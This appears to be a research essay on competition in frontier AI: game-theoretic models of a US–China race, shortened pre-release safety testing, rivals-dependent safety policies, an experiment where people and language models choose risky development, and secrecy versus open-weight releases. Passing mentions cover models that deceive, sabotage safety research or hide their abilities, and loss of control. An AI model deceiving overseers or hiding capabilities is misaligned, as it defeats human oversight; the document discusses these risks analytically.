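People who think a race is unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field) is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The payoffs below are those Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to describe the first view and those Katzke and Futerman propose instead.

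| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

A state that knows its rival will hold back still does better by racing in a prisoner's dilemma (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), but does much worse by racing in a trust dilemma (2 rather than 10). If it expects the rival to race, it should race in both games. A prisoner's dilemma therefore has one stable outcome, in which both race, while a trust dilemma also has a stable outcome in which neither does. An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties strong enough to deter cheating, whereas in a trust dilemma the two sides mainly need a way to check on each other.

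Katzke and Futerman derive the low payoff for racing alone from the premise used to justify racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A rival that believed this would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system that powerful would also threaten its builders if they lost control of it, and the few people who controlled it could overthrow their own government.

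Which game the two countries are in depends on how likely they think they are to lose control, as *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* shows with a simple model. Winning is worth W to a state, losing to the rival costs it W, and losing control costs both sides D. If a state builds superintelligence while its rival holds back, it loses control with probability q and otherwise wins, so its expected payoff is

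(1 − q) × W − q × D

If both states hold back, each gets zero. Racing alone is therefore a mistake when q, the probability of losing control, is greater than W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from losing control. If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a trust dilemma above it.

The same payoffs show how sure a state must be that its rival is holding back. It should hold back only if the probability that the rival does too is above (1 − q) × W / (q × D). With D at nine times W, this gives:

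| Chance of losing control | Kind of game | Confidence a state needs in its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 12% | Trust dilemma | 81% |
| 20% | Trust dilemma | 44% |
| 50% | Trust dilemma | 11% |

When the chance of disaster is just above the threshold, an agreement is possible in theory but needs nearly perfect verification. This gives some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay on AGI was influential in Washington. He argued that any treaty would be unstable because either side could break out of it too easily. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, which on these numbers is at or above the threshold. Officials who don't expect AGI soon presumably see hardly any danger of losing control of it, so the prisoner's dilemma remains the better description of the race as they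 see it.

Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which inspectors could tell apart from ordinary ones. They admit that better algorithms could change this. If algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, the same project would need a data centre only a thirty-sixth of the size in two years.

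### What China's plans stress

An agreement also depends on what each government believes the other is doing, and many in Washington believe that Beijing is racing to AGI. China's published plans, however, mostly concern the use of AI. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its main targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The state planning agency, writing in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that mattered because whole economies adopted them. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but promises only to "explore development paths" towards it.

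Chinese leaders have also presented their country as a partner in governing AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned against letting the technology become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The proposal is weak evidence of restraint, because it suits China while American chip controls are holding it back. Stronger evidence is that the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's chips in one project, which a serious state race to AGI would probably require.

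Chinese AI labs are more ambitious than their government's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though their companies spend a fraction of what American companies do. Their models put pressure on American developers whatever Beijing intends, so a more accurate understanding of Chinese policy would weaken the case for a race between governments but would not end the race between companies.

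Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that American racing could start the race with China that it is meant to win, by convincing Chinese leaders that they face domination if they fall behind and that mutual restraint is hopeless. There is a little evidence of this. When the Action Plan came out during the Shanghai conference, a Chinese participant complained that its opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list signs that no race to AGI had begun, including low government investment, researchers moving freely between countries and many frontier models that anyone can download. The last sign has since weakened, because by October 2026 China had put export controls on its largest models and Washington was discouraging American companies from using Chinese ones.

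## Safety testing under release deadlines

A company that fears a rival can save time most easily by shortening the safety tests between finishing a model and launching it. Testers check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives people. According to several news reports, OpenAI has cut the time it allows for these tests from months to days. OpenAI and Anthropic have also rewritten their safety policies so that some of their promises depend on what other developers do.

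### From six months to a few days

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people told the Financial Times in April 2025 that staff and outside groups now had only days to assess a new model and that the tests had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, and quotes a tester who thought OpenAI should be growing more cautious, not less.

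The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

| Model | Released | Reported testing time | What the time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 6 months | Tests and repeated changes to the model |
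| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 1 week | Tests for catastrophic risks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | Almost 1 week | Extra tests for help with biological weapons |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Days | Testers' access to the model |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July 2026 | About 2 weeks | Assessment for the US government during a limited preview |

These figures probably overstate the fall in testing time. OpenAI said it spent the six months on GPT-4 making the model safer, so that period includes work on the model as well as testing. Testers can also reuse much of what they built for earlier models. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations quicker.

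Tests that could settle whether a model is dangerous are often slow. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A developer that waited for a trial like this before every release would always be selling an outdated model. Frequent testing can also leave less time for careful testing. For this reason, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six in 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

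The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the Financial Times's sources blamed rivalry for OpenAI's cuts to safety testing, because the company wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. A tester quoted by Windows Central said instead that demand had grown and the company wanted its models out faster. A monopolist might also hurry to meet demand, though it wouldn't lose customers by making them wait. OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference, which fits rivalry better than demand.

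OpenAI could have given testers more time with o3 without delaying the launch, because it had shown the model's results almost four months before the release. The early version differed from the final one, so testing it wouldn't have settled everything, but it could have found the main dangers. The few days testers got may show only that OpenAI left testing until last.

### The week Anthropic took

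Anthropic faced a similar choice in February 2025, which Dario Amodei described to Bloomberg Businessweek. Days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned him that without the right safeguards it might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing out models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at over $60 billion. The testers offered to stay up all night and finish in 72 hours, but Amodei told them they wouldn't do a good job that way. They took almost a week, working with outside biosecurity experts, and concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared. Anthropic released it slightly late, and Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition.

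Anthropic comes out of the story well, but the story also suggests that a company in a hurry has more to fear from what safety tests might find than from the time they take. Refusing the 72-hour offer added three or four days. A bad result could have added months, because Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make such a weapon. Anthropic didn't switch those protections on until May 2025, so it might have had to hold Claude 3.7 Sonnet back for about three months unless it weakened the model or blocked some of its answers.

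### Missing reports and the cases of 2026

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card or model card. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Google said this was because the release was experimental, and it published the card a few weeks later. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a card that April, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

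The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made two complaints about OpenAI in 2026, the first about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, treats it as the company's first model with high capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety policy calls for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't seem to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy and that high cyber risk alone didn't require them, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

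In September the group said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on losing control of a model. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this may have broken the law. Anthropic, Google and Meta released new models in the same week (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026, *Model cards...collect 'em all?*), which suggests that the companies were watching one another. But a missing assessment doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests, and leaving it out saves little more than the time it takes to write.

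OpenAI has also delayed or abandoned releases. It launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, after a limited preview that the US government had asked for, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). At the end of September it dropped a planned release, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times, 2026).

More than two dozen people told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that by November many employees of the two companies thought their employers couldn't safely release their most capable models. Parekh (2026, *AI*) summarizes the debate as ranging from keeping future models for internal use to not training new ones at all. Only a halt to training would much delay more capable AI, since researchers would go on using the models kept in-house.

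### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, days after the reports of shortened tests, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of a change that made tests for disinformation voluntary. In 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

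If two companies both adopted OpenAI's clause and kept to its conditions, they couldn't keep undercutting each other, because each may relax its rules only when the other is less careful and must then remain the more careful of the two. But a third company with no such policy could lead both to relax their rules until they were only slightly more careful than it is.

Anthropic's policy used to bind it regardless of what its rivals did. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a new version, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls a substantial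 update. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do but won't promise to do alone.

Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic also cited reasons other than competition, saying that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that Washington had lost interest in safety rules, and that no company could meet the highest security standards by itself.

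The current policy makes delay depend on the state of the race:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads in highly capable models | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals at that level have strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To try to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
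| It is in a close race with a careless rival | No delay, though it would "strongly consider" one |

The first two promises cover only models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that come with a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The policy doesn't commit the company to wait in a close race with a careless rival, which is when race pressure is strongest.

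The rewrite probably saved Anthropic no time when it took effect. The company said it had never had to choose between pausing alone and carrying on, and that it had introduced its existing safeguards at a reasonable cost. The change could matter for later models, because the old promise to pause applied to training as well as release. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and in November 2026 it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

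### People and language models in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people respond to a rival who takes risks. They recruited participants online, paired them up and asked each to run a company developing a new technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs. In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earned 1.4 points more than a safe one, whatever the rival did. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know which round would be the last. The player who got furthest won 100 points, or split them in a tie.

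The more often a winner had chosen unsafe development, the more likely they were to have a setback that wiped out all their points. If they had chosen it every round, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

In a race of nine rounds, two players who always choose safety tie and get 59 points each. If both always choose unsafe development, they also tie, but each can expect 61 points in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and only 7 in the 90% version. Even in the 90% version, a player whose rival always plays safe can expect 99 points by choosing unsafe development once, which is enough to win and carries only a 10% chance of a setback. A player therefore gains most by being slightly less careful than the rival.

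Participants often chose unsafe development, even in the 90% version. Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. People behaved much the same in the 60% and 90% versions, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses run afterwards. The clearest is that players copied each other. If a player had just played safe and was level with the rival, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the player's odds of making an unsafe choice in the next round by about 1.8.

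The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated effects were slightly negative.

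Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how often people would take risks without a rival. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The figure was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. Each model's choices varied much less from race to race than people's did.

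In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it was ahead (20%), which fits the claim that falling behind leads to more risk-taking. But when the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk, it took more risks when it was ahead (63%) than when it was last (50%).

Some models may not have followed the race at all. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the players' positions only 22% of the time. So language models in this game are poor stand-ins for the people who run AI companies.

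### How much time shorter tests save

Cutting GPT-4's six months of testing to one week would have brought its release forward by about 25 weeks, if nothing else had delayed it. How much sooner the next, more capable model would arrive depends on what other work has to wait for the tests.

Suppose that a company's own researchers can't use a new model until the tests end, and that the model would make their research faster by a fraction b. Tests that last d weeks then delay later models by

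d × b / (1 + b)

weeks. Research continues at the old pace during the tests, and the company makes up the lost work at the new pace afterwards. The table uses this formula for the two middle rows.

| What waits for the tests | Delay to later models from one week of tests | Delay from six months of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Only the public release | Almost none | Almost none |
| Staff use as well, if the model makes research 10% faster | Less than a day | 2.4 weeks |
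| Staff use as well, if the model makes research 50% faster | 2 days | 9 weeks |
| The next training run as well | Up to 1 week | Up to 6 months |

The figures in the last row are upper limits because researchers keep improving their methods while a training run waits, as in Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay.

In practice companies seem to be near the top of the table, as Anthropic was when it gave its staff Claude Mythos Preview after a 24-hour check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before internal use, so testing can delay research a little. But a one-day check delays it by at most about eight hours, even if the model makes research 50% faster. Cutting the tests that come after staff start using a model brings forward its release and hardly anything else. If AI takes over more of the research, each day of tests before internal use will delay progress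 more, and rivals will have a stronger reason to shorten those tests.

A test can also find a problem that takes time to fix. If one model in ten needs three months of extra work, testing adds about nine days to the average wait for a release, on top of the time the tests take. A company that skips the tests avoids this delay but releases some models with the problem unfixed.

Money is a smaller obstacle. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumes that OpenAI would need $25 million to do the same work and that training GPT-6 would cost $25–75 billion, so testing would add a thousandth or less to the cost. People who work at AI labs told him that the real burden was complexity, staff and delay,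 and suggested a figure of about 1%. He allows another 1% for future rules, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips. Together, by his estimate, these would reduce a tenfold American lead over China in computing power to about 9.8-fold.

If a company could turn that 1–2% into effective compute, it would reach each level of capability one to five days sooner, depending on whether effective compute grows thirtyfold or fourfold a year. But Alexander's figure for training cost looks high for recent models. $25 million is 0.5% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. With the same tenfold allowance for staff and delay, testing would take about 5% of the budget. A company that dropped every test and spent the savings on research would then gain five days to two weeks.

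## Secrecy, publication and open models

Companies that shorten safety tests to keep up with rivals have also become less willing to explain how they build their models. The secrecy that comes with rivalry could slow AI progress, because researchers who can't read one another's results repeat one another's experiments. But several developers that are behind the frontier compete by giving away their methods and models, which speeds up the work of everyone who uses them.

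### How the leaders stopped publishing

At its founding in 2015, OpenAI promised to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Anyone could download GPT-1, its first language model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first. It did not release GPT-3's trained parameters, but it published the model's size and the mix of text it was trained on. The GPT-4 report of March 2023 left out the model's size, design, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing one.

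Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules about two years later. The Financial Times spoke to seven current and former scientists there, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals to publish and had to wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI. One of them said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025)).

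Meta stayed open for longer. After the weights (the trained parameters) of its first LLaMA models leaked in 2023, it tried to have them taken down, but that July it let anyone download Llama 2. A year later Mark Zuckerberg published an essay, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". But Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford (2025), and by April 2026 its new model, Muse Spark, was available only through Meta's own service. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Meta still planned to offer open versions "eventually".

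*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford and three other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators. Among the companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. In the 2025 edition, Google explains that it withholds compute figures because, along with other details, they could give competitors an idea of its approach. Smaller companies have also become less open. AI21 Labs published its model's training compute in 2024 but declined to in 2025.

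Counts of papers are less informative than these policies. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and found 969 from Google DeepMind, 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. Because Google DeepMind published far more, its new rules could affect other researchers more than OpenAI's silence. These totals don't show a trend, but *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers at five AI conferences with an author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen noticeably by 2024. That decline began before ChatGPT's launch, and growth in university research could explain some of it. Counts from OpenAlex, a free database of papers, can also mislead. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) warns that one of OpenAlex's main sources stopped adding new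 entries in May 2021, so every company seems to publish less after that date.

Rivalry was probably the main reason companies withheld the details of their best models, but there is no good evidence that it caused the broader decline in industry's share of papers.

### Why followers give their models away

Chinese developers had particular reasons to release open-weight models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, traces the trend to two shocks in late 2022, the American chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT. A company with few chips can't serve many customers itself, so it loses little by letting others run its model. It also gains users who would not have trusted an unfamiliar company's servers with their data.

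Free weights also take business away from the leaders. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter, so this overstates the shift. The price difference is real, though. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on hacking tasks that both models in each pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.28, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

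DeepSeek published its methods as well as its weights, including a design that cuts the memory a model needs while running. Followers also built on one another's releases. DeepSeek, for example, made its smaller R1 models by further training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

Companies tend to be open when they are behind. Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among the most widely used open ones, kept some of its strongest 2026 models closed. OpenAI and Google release open-weight models, but these are weaker than the ones they sell. If this pattern holds, a follower that catches up will stop publishing, and the field will lose its best source of open methods when those methods would be most useful to others.

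### How one secret got out

The first reasoning models show how long a company can keep a technique secret. OpenAI trained o1 partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The table lists the steps by which the technique became public, with their dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Reuters reports that some OpenAI staff see a breakthrough in Q*, a model that can solve school maths problems |
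| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO, a cheaper way to do reinforcement learning on language models |
| July 2024 | Reuters reports that OpenAI has a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly known as Q* |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview but not its training method |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek shows a preview of its own reasoning model |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its weights and a paper on the method |

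If Q* did lead to o1, OpenAI had the idea working at least ten months before it released a product. DeepSeek showed something similar ten weeks after the release and published its method a little over four months after it. So the technique stayed private for longer before the launch than after it. Epoch AI compares such a launch to the first four-minute mile, which other runners soon matched once they knew it was possible.

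DeepSeek had a head start, having published GRPO seven months before o1 came out. It might have built a reasoning model without OpenAI's example, only later. Its speed is therefore weak evidence of how fast a less prepared lab could copy a secret. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, may be a better guide. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

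The R1 paper may have saved other labs a lot of work, because it described two approaches that DeepSeek had tried without success. When companies publish only their best results, rivals are left to repeat the failures. Leading companies learned from R1 too. Meta reportedly set up several "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques, according to Arbel and Tokson.

### Staff and copied answers

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, which a six-month embargo on papers can't prevent. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google in 2021 to start a chatbot company, later returned, and joined OpenAI in June 2026, according to The Information. But staff probably move to the labs with the most chips more often than they leave them. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.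 Job moves may therefore spread ideas among the leaders without helping the followers much.

Followers gain more from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. About 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model.

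Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. The table gives the scores of R1 and three smaller models trained on its answers.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition maths (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

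The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 kept nearly all of R1's ability at maths but lost much of its ability at science, which depends more on knowledge. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not by enough to make up for the tenfold gap between many Chinese labs and the leaders. American AI companies want Washington to regulate distillation, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026).

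Companies also give away information on purpose. Some researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected both a culture of boasting and insider leaks to spread news of what labs could do. That news helps rivals even if they don't know the method, as o1's release showed.

### How far behind the open models are

If secrecy protected the leading companies well, open models should have fallen further behind as companies became more secretive after 2023. The estimates below measure how long ago a closed model first matched the best open one.

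| Date | Lag of open models | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 4.3 months | R1 against o1-preview, on several benchmarks |
| January–September 2025 | 6–10 months | Hacking (AISI) |
| October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI's combined index |
| January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI's combined index |
| Spring 2026 | 4–6 months | Public benchmarks |
| Spring 2026 | 8–10 months | Private benchmarks |
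| June 2026 | 3.4 months | Artificial Analysis's combined index |
| July 2026 | 4–7 months | Hacking (AISI) |
| September 2026 | About 7 months | Assembling furniture from photos (Epoch AI) |
| October 2026 | 6–7 months | Hacking (Epoch AI) |

The measured lag of open models depends more on the choice of test than on the date. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found that the lag was almost twice as long on those with questions hidden from developers. It attributes this to open-model developers training, deliberately or not, on material close to the public tests. Companies that test open models privately often run them through outside providers, and faults in those services can make the models look slightly worse than they are.

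The same analysis found that the lag was shortest around R1's release and has grown since. On Epoch AI's index it grew only from three months to four, while AISI found that open models were catching up at hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that the gap had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months. These findings could all be right if followers caught up quickly until early 2025 and the gap has since stayed roughly the same or widened slightly.

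These methods can also miss a recent jump by the leaders, because they measure the lag only at levels that open models have already reached. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the score GPT-5.4 had set 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model was already nine points ahead. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will soon match the large gains in hacking that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that April. Unreleased models would make the true lag longer still.

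Leading AI developers publish less than they used to, but followers haven't fallen behind by a matching amount. Followers seem to make up for most of what the leaders no longer publish, though their growing supply of chips and skilled staff could be masking some of the effect of secrecy.

### Does secrecy slow the frontier?

The effect of secrecy depends on whether secrets come out late or never. Suppose Google DeepMind finds a method that gives 10% more effective compute and holds the paper back for six months. At the growth rates used earlier, rivals who don't find it themselves will be 10 to 25 days behind where they could have been. They will regain those days soon after the paper comes out, so the embargo slows the field very little in the long run.

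A finding that never leaves the lab that made it causes a lasting loss of progress. The earlier estimate of how much compute rivals waste assumed three equal labs whose research speed rises with the square root of the research they can draw on. Under that assumption, if the share of its rivals' research that each lab can use falls from three quarters to half, its research slows by about 11%. Better algorithms contribute about half of the growth in effective compute, so overall progress slows by about 6%, or three weeks a year. If the share falls to a quarter, the loss is about six weeks a year. These losses accumulate, but the spread of reasoning models from o1 to R1 suggests that important secrets rarely last for years once a product reveals them.

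Secrecy can also speed up progress, because investors have more reason to pay for research that rivals can't copy at once. Gan's model is an extreme case of this, in which full publication ends the contest between labs. In the three-lab example, secrecy would make up for the fall from three quarters to a half if it led the labs to buy 25% more research compute. That isn't a large increase when compute at the leading labs grows severalfold a year. Secrecy could therefore have sped up the frontier, if investors would have paid noticeably less without it.

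Companies that trail the leaders and release open models publish some of the methods that the leaders keep secret. Everyone can use these methods, including the leaders, who have the chips to get the most out of them. Open models also put pressure on prices. A closed model can command a high price only until a cheap open one matches it, so if open models trail by four months instead of eight, the developer has half as long to earn back the closed model's cost. The developer could respond by training the next model sooner or by spending less on it. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI and Google mostly kept to their release schedules.

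On this evidence, secrecy has probably slowed frontier progress by a few weeks a year at most, and may not have slowed it at all. Open releases have had a larger effect by speeding up deployment, since they give people cheap and capable models within months of the best closed ones.

The most useful new evidence on this question would be dated research logs from two or three leading labs, which would show how often they ran the same experiments and how long each took to discover what another already knew. No company would publish such logs, but METR has reviewed confidential evidence at Anthropic, and a reviewer with similar access to several labs could report the overlap without revealing the experiments. Google DeepMind could also disclose how many papers it has delayed or refused since 2025, and outsiders could then check how long rivals took to find the same results. It is harder to study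 how investors would respond to open publication, because that would take a lab that published everything and tried to raise billions of dollars.

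## Whether AI progress sped up after 2022

If the race after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 brought advanced AI closer, AI should have improved faster afterwards than before. It did, but the speedup came in 2024, more than a year after the launch. The training runs behind the leading labs' best models seem to have grown more slowly than before. There are so few measurements from before ChatGPT that only a very large speedup would stand out.

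The table compares growth before and after. The compute and index figures use data from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and most of the time-horizon figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Measure | Before | After | Date of the change | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, OpenAI's main models | 4.5× a year (GPT-3 to GPT-4) | 1.6× a year (GPT-4 to GPT-5) | Slower after GPT-4 | 3 models |
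| Training compute, largest known run | 4.5× a year (GPT-3 to GPT-4) | 3.9× a year (GPT-4 to Grok 4) | No clear change | 3 models |
| Cost of a frontier training run | 3.5× a year for the whole period | – | Unknown | One overall rate |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× a year (older estimate) | 6× a year (newer estimate) | Unknown, since the methods differ | Two separate studies |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | April 2024 (90% range: March 2023 to August 2024) | 17 record-setting models |
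| METR's time horizons | Doubling every 198 days (GPT-3 to GPT-4) | Doubling every 131 days since 2023 (95% range: 107 to 161) | Between February and October 2024 | 3 models before 2023, 11 record-setters since |

### Testing for a bend

To test whether growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index had sped up, Epoch AI took the 17 models between December 2021 and November 2025 that each beat every earlier model. It fitted a straight line to their scores over time, then a line that could change slope once, at whatever date fitted best. For quantities that grow exponentially, such as training compute, analysts first take the logarithm, which turns steady growth into a straight line. The index already works much like a logarithm, so its scores don't need this step.

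A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it is more flexible. The test is whether it fits better by more than luck would explain. Around the straight line, the squared gaps between the line and the 17 scores add up to 237. Around the best bent line, which changes slope on 8 April 2024, they add up to 138. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) weighs this gain against the extra flexibility:

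AIC = n × ln(squared gaps / n) + 2k

where n is the number of points and k is how many values the line needs. A straight line needs two, a starting level and a slope. A bent one needs four, because it adds a second slope and a date. The results are:

- straight line: 17 × ln(237/17) + 4 = 48.8
- line with a bend: 17 × ln(138/17) + 8 = 43.6

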